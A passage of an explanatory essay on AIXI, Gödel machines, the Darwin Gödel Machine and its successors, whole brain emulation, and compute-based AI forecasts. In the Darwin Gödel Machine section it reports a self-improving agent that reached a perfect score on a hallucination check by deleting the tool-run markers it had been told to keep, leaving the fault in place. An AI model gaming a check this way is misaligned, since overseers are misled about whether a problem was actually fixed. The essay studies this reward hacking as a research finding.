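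No comparable guarantee exists for agents that act. In Hutter's example, an agent chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward in every future cycle and the other to no reward ever again, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is an environment in which its first action leaves it with no reward ever again. So no agent, including AIXI, can come close to the best possible result in every environment.

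No agent has a higher average expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments, when the environments are weighted by simplicity as above. This follows almost directly from the definition, because AIXI's equation maximises that average. Hutter also claimed in the 2003 paper that no program could learn to solve problems significantly faster, which is a stronger statement that he expected to be true but did not prove.

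Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But in 2015 Hutter and the computer scientist Jan Leike showed that every agent, including one that acts at random, is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count.

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the weighted average into a measure of intelligence. An agent's universal intelligence is

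Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ)

where μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(μ) is the agent's expected reward in it. Genewein and colleagues use the measure informally, to argue that intelligence is a continuum with human-level AI somewhere below superintelligence and AIXI at the top. AIXI's place at the top is not a discovery, since the measure and the agent share the same weighting. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either.

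AIXI is incomputable because a computer would have to run every possible program to find out which ones fit the observations. There are infinitely many programs, some never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify the ones that don't. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that even a nearly optimal policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can always work out the right action and stop. They also constructed a nearly optimal version that is computable in the limit, which means a program could keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on a good one, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

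### A version with a time limit

Hutter's paper also describes AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each one t steps per cycle. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before acting, generate every possible proof up to a fixed length. Keep each program for which there is a proof that it never overstates the reward it will obtain.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
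3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and an estimate of future reward.
4. Perform the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's reward estimates are at least as high as those of any program that fits its length and time limits and provably never overestimates its reward. If such a program could match human intelligence, AIXItl would do as well. It would then be a procedure for building a very capable agent with an absurd amount of computation, but the theorem does not show that such a program exists. AIXItl also excludes programs that act well but cannot prove their estimates.

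AIXItl's computation time for each action grows as 2^l times t, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time allowed for each program. A 100-bit program is about as long as a twelve-letter word, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, strings of that length. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40,000 years to run each one for a single step, and AIXItl would have to do this for every action. Ten more bits would make it about a thousand times slower. At 1,000 bits, which is still a few lines of code, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs, far more than even a computer powered by a star could run. The proofs in step 1 are usually longer than the programs, so checking them takes even longer. Hutter concludes that a direct implementation is possible for toy environments at best.

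In his theory of AIXI, Hutter measures how much experience an agent needs and deliberately ignores how much computing it needs. Yet the amount of computing decides whether anyone can build a design that has to run on hardware. Hutter considers an agent that receives a message encrypted with RSA, together with the public key, which is the product of two large prime numbers. A short program can decrypt the message by finding the two primes, so AIXI needs very little information to learn the task. On a real computer, that program would take impossibly long.

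### Approximations and language models

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published an approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple predictors that look only at recent history, because a computer can add up that family's weights quickly, and they replaced exhaustive planning with random samples of possible futures. Without being told the rules, the agent learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. In a version of Pac-Man where it could sense only its surroundings, it learned to play reasonably but fell well short of the best possible score. These results show that AIXI's combination of weighted predictors and planning can work on small problems, but they are not evidence about an agent that considers every program, because this one could not represent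 most programs.

More recent work connects AIXI to language models. If a model gives the next word a probability p, that word can be stored in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at 50% and three bits at 12.5%. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text. A perfect compressor would find the shortest program that produces the data, which is close to what Solomonoff's predictor does. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model on very broad data can be seen as an approximation of this ideal that improves with scale. They also cite work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and suggest combining it with explicit planning to get a general agent.

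The argument gives some reason to think that current methods have no fundamental theoretical ceiling below superintelligence. It assumes that the model is expressive enough and that training finds good solutions, and engineers would want evidence for both assumptions. The DeepMind researchers call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training procedure, given the same data. The specialised method might outperform AIXI on a narrow set of tasks.

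### The choice of language and the missing agent

A program's length depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms the reference machine that runs it. Hutter considered this a slight problem, because an interpreter of fixed length can translate any general-purpose language into any other. For prediction, this is a fair reply. If the interpreter adds 1,000 bits, the limit on total squared error rises by about 350, and enough data will make up for that.

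An agent that acts may never get the evidence that would correct its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's example of a "dogmatic prior". Their reference machine gives a high weight to environments in which the agent never receives reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent then sticks to that policy, however poor, and never makes the observation that would show the penalty isn't real. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice and suggest training the predictor on as much varied data as possible. This is sensible, but the designer's choice of data then partly replaces AIXI's weighting, which was supposed to work without assumptions.

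Another objection is that AIXI cannot correctly represent itself as part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains a correct description of it. For the same reason, it cannot correctly represent a second AIXI that it has to cooperate or compete with. Hutter saw a related difficulty with robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out and then stop for good, with no chance to learn from the experience. He concluded that such a machine would need some built-in survival behaviour.

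*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, addresses the problem of the missing agent. The agent it defines predicts its own future actions as well as its observations, so it treats itself as one more uncertain part of the world. Several of these universal agents can form consistent predictions about each other by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when either definite answer would be false. The extension repairs the definition but does not bring the agent closer to being built, because the oracle is no more computable than AIXI.

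### A machine that waits for proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines a different ideal, a machine that starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be quite poor, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function (the formula for what it should maximise). The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old software, including the proof searcher.

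Schmidhuber proved that each such rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. Leaving the code alone would include continuing to search for a better rewrite, so if switching now is provably better than leaving the code alone, it is also better than waiting. A machine that accepted every small improvement might get stuck with one that blocked a larger improvement later, and the proof requirement prevents this.

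The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some changes that would help. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much better without a proof, but engineers routinely adopt changes they have tested but not proved. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, a change that the machine has proved to be good may still turn out badly.

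Suitable proofs are probably out of reach for modern AI. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, give the example of adding a seemingly useful software-testing tool to a coding agent. Nobody has axioms from which to derive whether the tool will help. That depends on how the language model was trained, and a tool designed for one setting may confuse the agent in another.

### Testing in place of proof

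The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with a single simple one. In each round it picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks, then more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

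This tolerance mattered because the best agent's ancestry included two steps, in rounds 4 and 56, where the score fell. Zhang and colleagues also ran two comparison versions, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive, so a single bad change held back everything after it.

The improvements were practical. The agent learned to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. Switching to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised the final agent's score on SWE-bench to 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two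 weeks and cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as either comparison version.

The system's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent designed by people scored 51% on the same tasks, so the system roughly matched human designers in the spring of 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Comparing the first and last agents is still informative, since the same language model powered both, but the final score is weak evidence of what coding agents can do today.

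In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model made up results from tools it had never run. They had the program insert markers whenever a tool really ran, and a hidden checker looked for those markers in the model's text. One agent actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The checker then had nothing to detect, but the fault remained.

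### Successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. That is plausible, but the same assumption about writing poetry, for example, would not be. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by making the procedure for proposing changes editable too. On Polyglot the gain was similar to before, from 8.4% to 26.7%. Differences were larger in other fields. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the new system reached a median accuracy of 71%, compared with zero for the original and 59% for a version that people had adapted to the task. The difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant.

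They also tested whether the skill of improving agents carries over to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took agents from earlier runs on other tasks and gave each 50 rounds to produce a good grader. Agents from the new system raised the score from 0 to 63%, while those from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did not raise it. The older system had therefore become better at its tasks without getting noticeably better at improving agents in general. The new system had added useful procedures to its own code, such as keeping a log of which changes had worked.

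The agents from earlier runs started at zero because the new task was so different from their old ones. Their advantage faded in longer runs. After 200 rounds, the experienced agents reached 64% and a system that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system started from ProofAutoGrader, a hand-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The researchers say their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

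Other successors changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because a mediocre program may have good descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one of the machine's agents, running on GPT-5, solved 57% of a smaller selection of SWE-bench problems and matched the best agents designed by hand. The machine's inventors also proved that, under certain assumptions, exact knowledge of every agent's potential as an ancestor would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The working system has only estimates from the descendants it has tested, so the theorem is again about an ideal system. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Newer relatives include the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

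### How much a working relative proves

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* calls the Darwin Gödel Machine the first practical Gödel machine built on a language model. That description uses the name loosely, as a comparison with the original Gödel machine shows.

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for accepting a change | Proof of higher expected utility | Test results | Test results |
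| What it can rewrite | All its software, including the proof searcher | The agent's tools and workflow | The agent and the procedure that proposes changes |
| What stays fixed | The hardware | The language model, the drafting of improvements, the choice of parents and the tests | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Guarantee | Optimal relative to its axioms | None | None |

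A proof of optimality is evidence about an idealized design, while a related working system provides evidence only about the features the two share. All three designs use an improved program to make the next improvement, and the experiments show that this can produce real gains over 80 or 100 rounds. Neither working system contains a proof searcher, so nobody knows whether a proof searcher would find a useful rewrite in a reasonable time.

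A demand for proof would not necessarily have stopped the agent from deleting the markers. A Gödel machine maximises whatever utility function its designers write down. If that function were the checker's score, deleting the markers would raise it, and the machine could in principle prove this and go ahead. Its proofs protect against changes that lower the utility function, but they don't ensure that the function expresses what the designers wanted.

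## The brain as proof of possibility, and the progress of brain emulation

The human brain is an existence proof for general intelligence. An existence proof is a working example, natural or artificial, that shows something of a given kind is possible. The brain shows that physics allows general intelligence in 1.4 kilograms of matter running on about 20 watts. Unlike AIXI, which has an exact definition but which nobody can run, the brain works even though nobody can fully specify it.

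The brain's existence proves that human-level intelligence is possible in living tissue, but people who expect superintelligence, meaning systems far above that level, need further arguments. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a machine could have more neurons than a person, run faster, and share what it learned with its copies. These points are reasonable, since a human skull has to fit through a birth canal and nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second. But they are engineering arguments, and the brain's existence doesn't establish them. It also doesn't show that a different design, such as a language model, can match the brain, or that people will ever be able to copy a brain.

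### Birds and aircraft

Birds prove that things heavier than air can fly. A sceptic in 1900 could accept that and still have a good argument against aircraft, because the heaviest flying birds weigh only about 20 kilograms. If every length in a bird doubles, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. The bird then has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up, which takes about eleven times the power, while its muscles are only eight times as heavy. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a similar argument in the early 1900s.

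Newcomb's reasoning was right for muscle, but a petrol engine delivers far more power per kilogram. In 1903 the Wright brothers flew a machine that weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. They borrowed one idea from birds, twisting the wingtips to keep their balance. Most inventors who copied the flapping failed. The Wrights used fixed wings and propellers instead. Aircraft soon flew faster and carried more than any bird, though they still can't feed or heal themselves as birds do.

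Birds showed that flight was possible, but nobody could have used them to predict that the first airplane would fly in 1903 or to design its propeller. An airliner uses far more energy than a goose, and a machine made of chips might likewise need megawatts to do the thinking that neurons do on 20 watts.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes tries to draw a stronger conclusion from the existence proof. He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and repeats across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which contains at most 750 megabytes of information, most of it not about the brain, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated. Yet it allowed humans to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to its design for the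 purpose. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is a very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He expects this algorithm to lead to superintelligence, and he thinks language models never will.

He also gives estimates, which he acknowledges involve a lot of guesswork. He estimates that training a human-level system would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language model of 2022, and that a single gaming graphics card might be enough. Once the new approach could do anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. In 2025 he wrote that its arrival was "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

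GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Ten H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²², in 23 days at full speed, which is fairly close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects. The figure of a thousandth is much less certain than this arithmetic, because brain-based estimates of training compute differ by many orders of magnitude.

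One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859 and that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. This example supports his argument because it shows that a valuable answer can go undiscovered for a very long time. Another objection is that existing AI will find the new algorithm first, so the algorithm would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal. Byrnes disagreed in 2025 because he expected language models to remain helpful research tools rather than become independent researchers.

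The best replies accept that the algorithm may exist but dispute that it would appear suddenly. A reader called Ryan argued that the core of today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they still took years of research. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would presumably be inefficient and run on large clusters, and companies could combine them with language models. Ryan expected such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

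Another reader argued that because natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations. Researchers who had found half of them should then already have something worth using. Byrnes replied that half a brain-like system may do nothing that language models can't do better, in which case hardly anyone would notice it. A third reader added that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may not get it to run until the last piece is in place, even though all the earlier engines it developed from worked. That is a good answer to the argument from evolution, but it shows only that a sudden jump is possible.

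People also dispute whether the brain's algorithm is better. Several newer architectures for language models perform about as well as the standard one without clearly beating it. One reader concluded that most progress comes from scale, but the similar results might equally reflect a weakness these architectures share. The brain has more than 100 trillion connections, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. The brain may therefore need little data because of its size, in which case a gaming card would be less likely to match it.

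The existence proof supports the first part of Byrnes's argument fairly well, because something in the brain learns in ways that no published program fully reproduces. It doesn't support his claims about the gaming card and the 30 person-years, which make his scenario so different from everyone else's.

They are also very hard to test. Drexler's critics could calculate how much an arm of a given stiffness would tremble, but Byrnes's algorithm has no parts to examine. If a brain-inspired program disappoints, Byrnes can say it used the wrong algorithm. Twenty years without visible progress would also fit his view, since he expects the approach to look irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds. Some events would count against him, such as language models reaching superintelligence, a brain-like method spending ten years improving slowly through the human range, or neuroscientists working out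 the cortex and finding an algorithm that engineers already use. The first two would come too late for anyone who had to decide whether to prepare for his scenario.

### The 2008 roadmap

Whole brain emulation also relies on the brain as proof of possibility, but critics can examine the parts of the proposal. Engineers would need to know how each kind of neuron and synapse (a junction where neurons pass signals) behaves. They would not need a theory of how billions of neurons produce thought, which Byrnes's researchers would have to discover.

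After a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the work into three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them finely enough to see the synapses.
2. **Translation.** Software lines up the images, traces every neuron and identifies its type. It then gives each part the numbers that govern its behaviour, such as the strength of a synapse.
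3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment.

How hard it is to emulate a brain depends on the level of detail. A model of molecules needs a vast amount of simple data, while a model of whole neurons needs far less data but a better understanding of what neurons do. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some level the finer details stop mattering, which they call scale separation. This is why a program that emulates an old games console can ignore the electrons in the console's chips. But engineers designed the console that way, and the brain, which nobody designed, may not have the same separation.

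The roadmap estimates the computing needed to run a human brain in real time at each level, and the year when a machine that powerful would cost $1 million. These are six of its levels:

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10² | 2008 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 2019 |
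| Voltages and currents along each neuron | 10²² | 10⁴ | 2033 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044 |
| Amounts of proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10¹⁴ | 2111 |

Most people at the workshop thought the right level of detail for emulating a brain was somewhere between spikes and small molecules. Across that range, the computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million and the projected date by 25 years, so uncertainty about biology matters more here than uncertainty about chips. The chip forecast was also too optimistic. In 2019, $1 million bought roughly a hundredth of the computing power projected for that year.

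The most recent survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1–2 terabytes of memory. A single top graphics chip can do the arithmetic, but it holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model has to run on several chips that constantly exchange signals. With the same requirements per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would need about 10¹⁷ operations per second and one to three petabytes. Large data centres can already supply that, if the simple neuron model is good enough.

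### Worm, fly and mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

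| Animal | Neurons | Share of wiring mapped | What the best models reproduced | Main data missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical, with 136 neurons | Signals outside the wiring, electrical properties of most neurons |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Responses in feeding and grooming circuits, with 127,400 neurons | Real synapse strengths, resting activity, chemical modulation |
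| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% in the largest dense map | Activity in pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring | Nearly all the wiring, and activity outside small regions |

The worm is the most instructive case because it has had a wiring map, or connectome, since 1986, yet nobody has emulated it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a crawling worm, but signals in its simulation went only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm added signals from the body back to the neurons in 2024. Its builders modelled 136 neurons in detail, but they could check the single-neuron models against electrical recordings for only five of them.

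The wiring map also leaves out some of the signals. In 2023 experimenters activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that act outside the synapses. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. A purely statistical approach needs a lot of data. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, or some 15 to 20 seconds. Extending this to 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

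Emulation has gone better with the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a complete map of a female fly's brain into a working model. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, which slowly leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, and used it for all 50 million synapses. They tuned it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The model's results then matched 91% of 164 experimental results, including some from tests that silenced particular neurons in living flies.

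That is strong evidence that a wiring map contains a lot of usable information, though it comes mostly from the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already understood well. Unlike a real fly's brain, the model also has no activity until somebody stimulates it, and it leaves out the direct electrical connections between neurons.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walks, grooms and feeds. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* (2026) quotes the company's claim to have the first embodied whole-brain emulation with multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026) points out that Eon published the code of the brain model, which was largely Shiu's earlier work, but not the new link between brain and body.

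The link between the simulated brain and the virtual body matters a great deal. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), events in the virtual world excite chosen sensory neurons every 15 milliseconds, and a handful of output neurons control the body. Two types of output neuron steer, one sets the forward speed, and one extends the mouthparts. A real fly uses its nerve cord to coordinate its six legs, but the brain map doesn't include the cord, so other software had to turn commands like "faster" and "left" into steps.

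A lifelike walk can be misleading, as a deliberately absurd experiment shows. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have supplied what the worm's wiring could not, and the walk revealed nothing about worms or flies. For this reason, Shiu's silencing tests are better evidence than Eon's video.

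In September 2026, within days of the release of a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, programmers produced demonstrations of fly brains playing *Doom* and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations contained no full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had overlearned one song and made little use of its visual input.

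Nothing comparable exists for the mouse. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of them. The best recordings follow about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain's neurons, at two images per second, which is far too slow to detect single spikes.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but even Schons, who is optimistic, thinks that mapping the wiring alone would take about five. He budgets $100 million for the map, or $1.40 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map, but it would have to fall by another factor of 70 to meet Schons's budget.

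### Ready parts and an unready whole

NASA's nine technology readiness levels can be used to compare the parts of this project. At level 3 an experiment has shown that the critical idea works, at level 4 components work together in a laboratory, and at level 6 a prototype works under realistic conditions. A rating applies to a particular job, so an electron microscope is at level 9 for photographing a fly's brain but much lower for a human's. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the results so far.

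| Component | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging the wiring | 9: several complete maps | 4: one cubic millimetre |
| Tracing and proofreading | 8: complete, after decades of person-years | 3: 104 neurons fully checked in that sample |
| Recording all neurons at once | 3: whole-brain images that blur single cells | 1: no known method |
| Working out each neuron's behaviour from its structure | 3: works for some circuits | 2: an idea |
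| Computing | 9: one graphics chip is enough | 5: full-scale test runs with simplified neurons |
| Simulated body | 5: walks, flies and follows scents | 4: muscle-driven models can walk |
| Complete emulation | 3 | 2 |

The complete fly emulation is only at level 3 because every component has to work, so the hardest one limits the whole emulation. Averaging the fly column would give about 6, which would make the project look closer to completion than it is. More computing power won't help if nobody knows how strong the synapses are. The worm, for example, still hasn't been emulated, even though its map is complete, a laptop can run the model and the virtual body crawls.

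The wiring and activity data in a brain model also have to match. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers must record an animal's activity first and then map the same animal's wiring. Such datasets are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and most models combine the wiring of one individual with the activity of others. Even in worms of the same age and sex, up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ. A model may fail because its wiring and activity data come from different animals, even if both datasets are excellent.

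Finally, each connection between components must be engineered separately. For example, a simulated brain can't move a simulated body until someone specifies which neuron moves which muscle, and by how much. If a trained network sets this mapping instead, it can hide mistakes in the brain model, as it did in the sphinx. The field has no agreed test for detecting this, although Zanichelli and colleagues recommend checking how a model responds when experimenters disturb it.

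The date of a human brain emulation is therefore very uncertain, even assuming that one is possible. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a model many times with random values for the required level of detail, the funding, and the progress of scanning, computing and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of success before 2064, provided that emulation is feasible. Emulation tended to arrive early in runs where a coarse model of the brain was enough, but the worm's neuropeptides are a reason to doubt that a coarse model will be enough.

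## Models that turn computing trends into dates

Sandberg's emulation model belongs to a family of forecasts that turn trends in computing into dates. The ones about AI mostly follow the same steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train the system with today's methods.
2. Project how many operations a dollar will buy in each future year.
3. Project how much a developer will spend on its largest training run.
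4. Project how far better algorithms will cut the number of operations needed.
5. Combine steps 2 to 4 into the effective compute available each year, and find the first year in which it reaches the requirement from step 1.

Forecasters have about six decades of data for step 2 and roughly one decade for steps 3 and 4. They have none for step 1, because nobody has trained the system yet.

### Cotra's biological anchors

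The best-known model of this kind is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as an AI model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from superintelligence, though the two might arrive close together.

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, and looked for ways to put a number on it. Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, lists the six she settled on:

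| Anchor | What it is based on | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
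| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The horizon is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The effect of a change can be seen immediately in a model that predicts the next word, but might take years to see in one that learns to run a company. Cotra named the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for a factor of 100,000 between the short and long anchors.

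On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output, and that the efficiency of algorithms would double every two to three years.

A simplified version of the calculation starts with GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10²³ operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times higher, which is 38 doublings. Cheaper computing adds 0.4 doublings a year, higher spending 0.5 and better algorithms about 0.4, or 1.3 in total. At that rate, 38 doublings take 29 years, which gives 2049.

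The full model mixed all the anchors, with spending rising faster before 2025. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the draft, Cotra warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

### What happened to the inputs

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these assumptions with later data. It relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for about three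 quarters of the gap.

Cotra had taken the figure mainly from a single paper, which measured how many operations it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and found that the number had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can improve faster on a fixed benchmark than on a vague goal. Even without that adjustment, the rate would have been only about 70% a year, so most of the error came from the choice of task. Later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks like AlexNet's than on the hardest ones. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

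With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the 38 doublings take 11 years instead of 29, and the date moves from 2049 to 2031. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's full model gives 2030.

The growth rate matters more than the anchors, although the anchors drew most of the ridicule, particularly the one that counts worms. If the requirement were a thousand times higher, the date would move by about eight years at Cotra's rate but only three at the observed rate. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued early on that the complicated model depended on one or two numbers. He thought the falling price of chips was the decisive one and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values instead of ranges for some of the most important inputs. Both criticisms have held up well. The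 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that still looks good six years later. That is fair to Cotra, but it is easier to see which inputs needed correcting in hindsight. Another forecaster recalls putting different numbers into the same spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of around 2030. The method could therefore produce Cotra's date or the earlier one, depending on inputs that nobody could yet check.

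The requirement remains mostly untested. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations by 2020 standards. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If that growth continues, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029.

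### How small errors compound

Cotra's errors mostly pointed in the same direction, and such errors multiply. The 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues calculated can show how fast. Suppose that its three factors, for hardware, investment and algorithms, are all 30% too high or 30% too low:

| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Years to grow ten-billionfold |
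|---|---|---|---|
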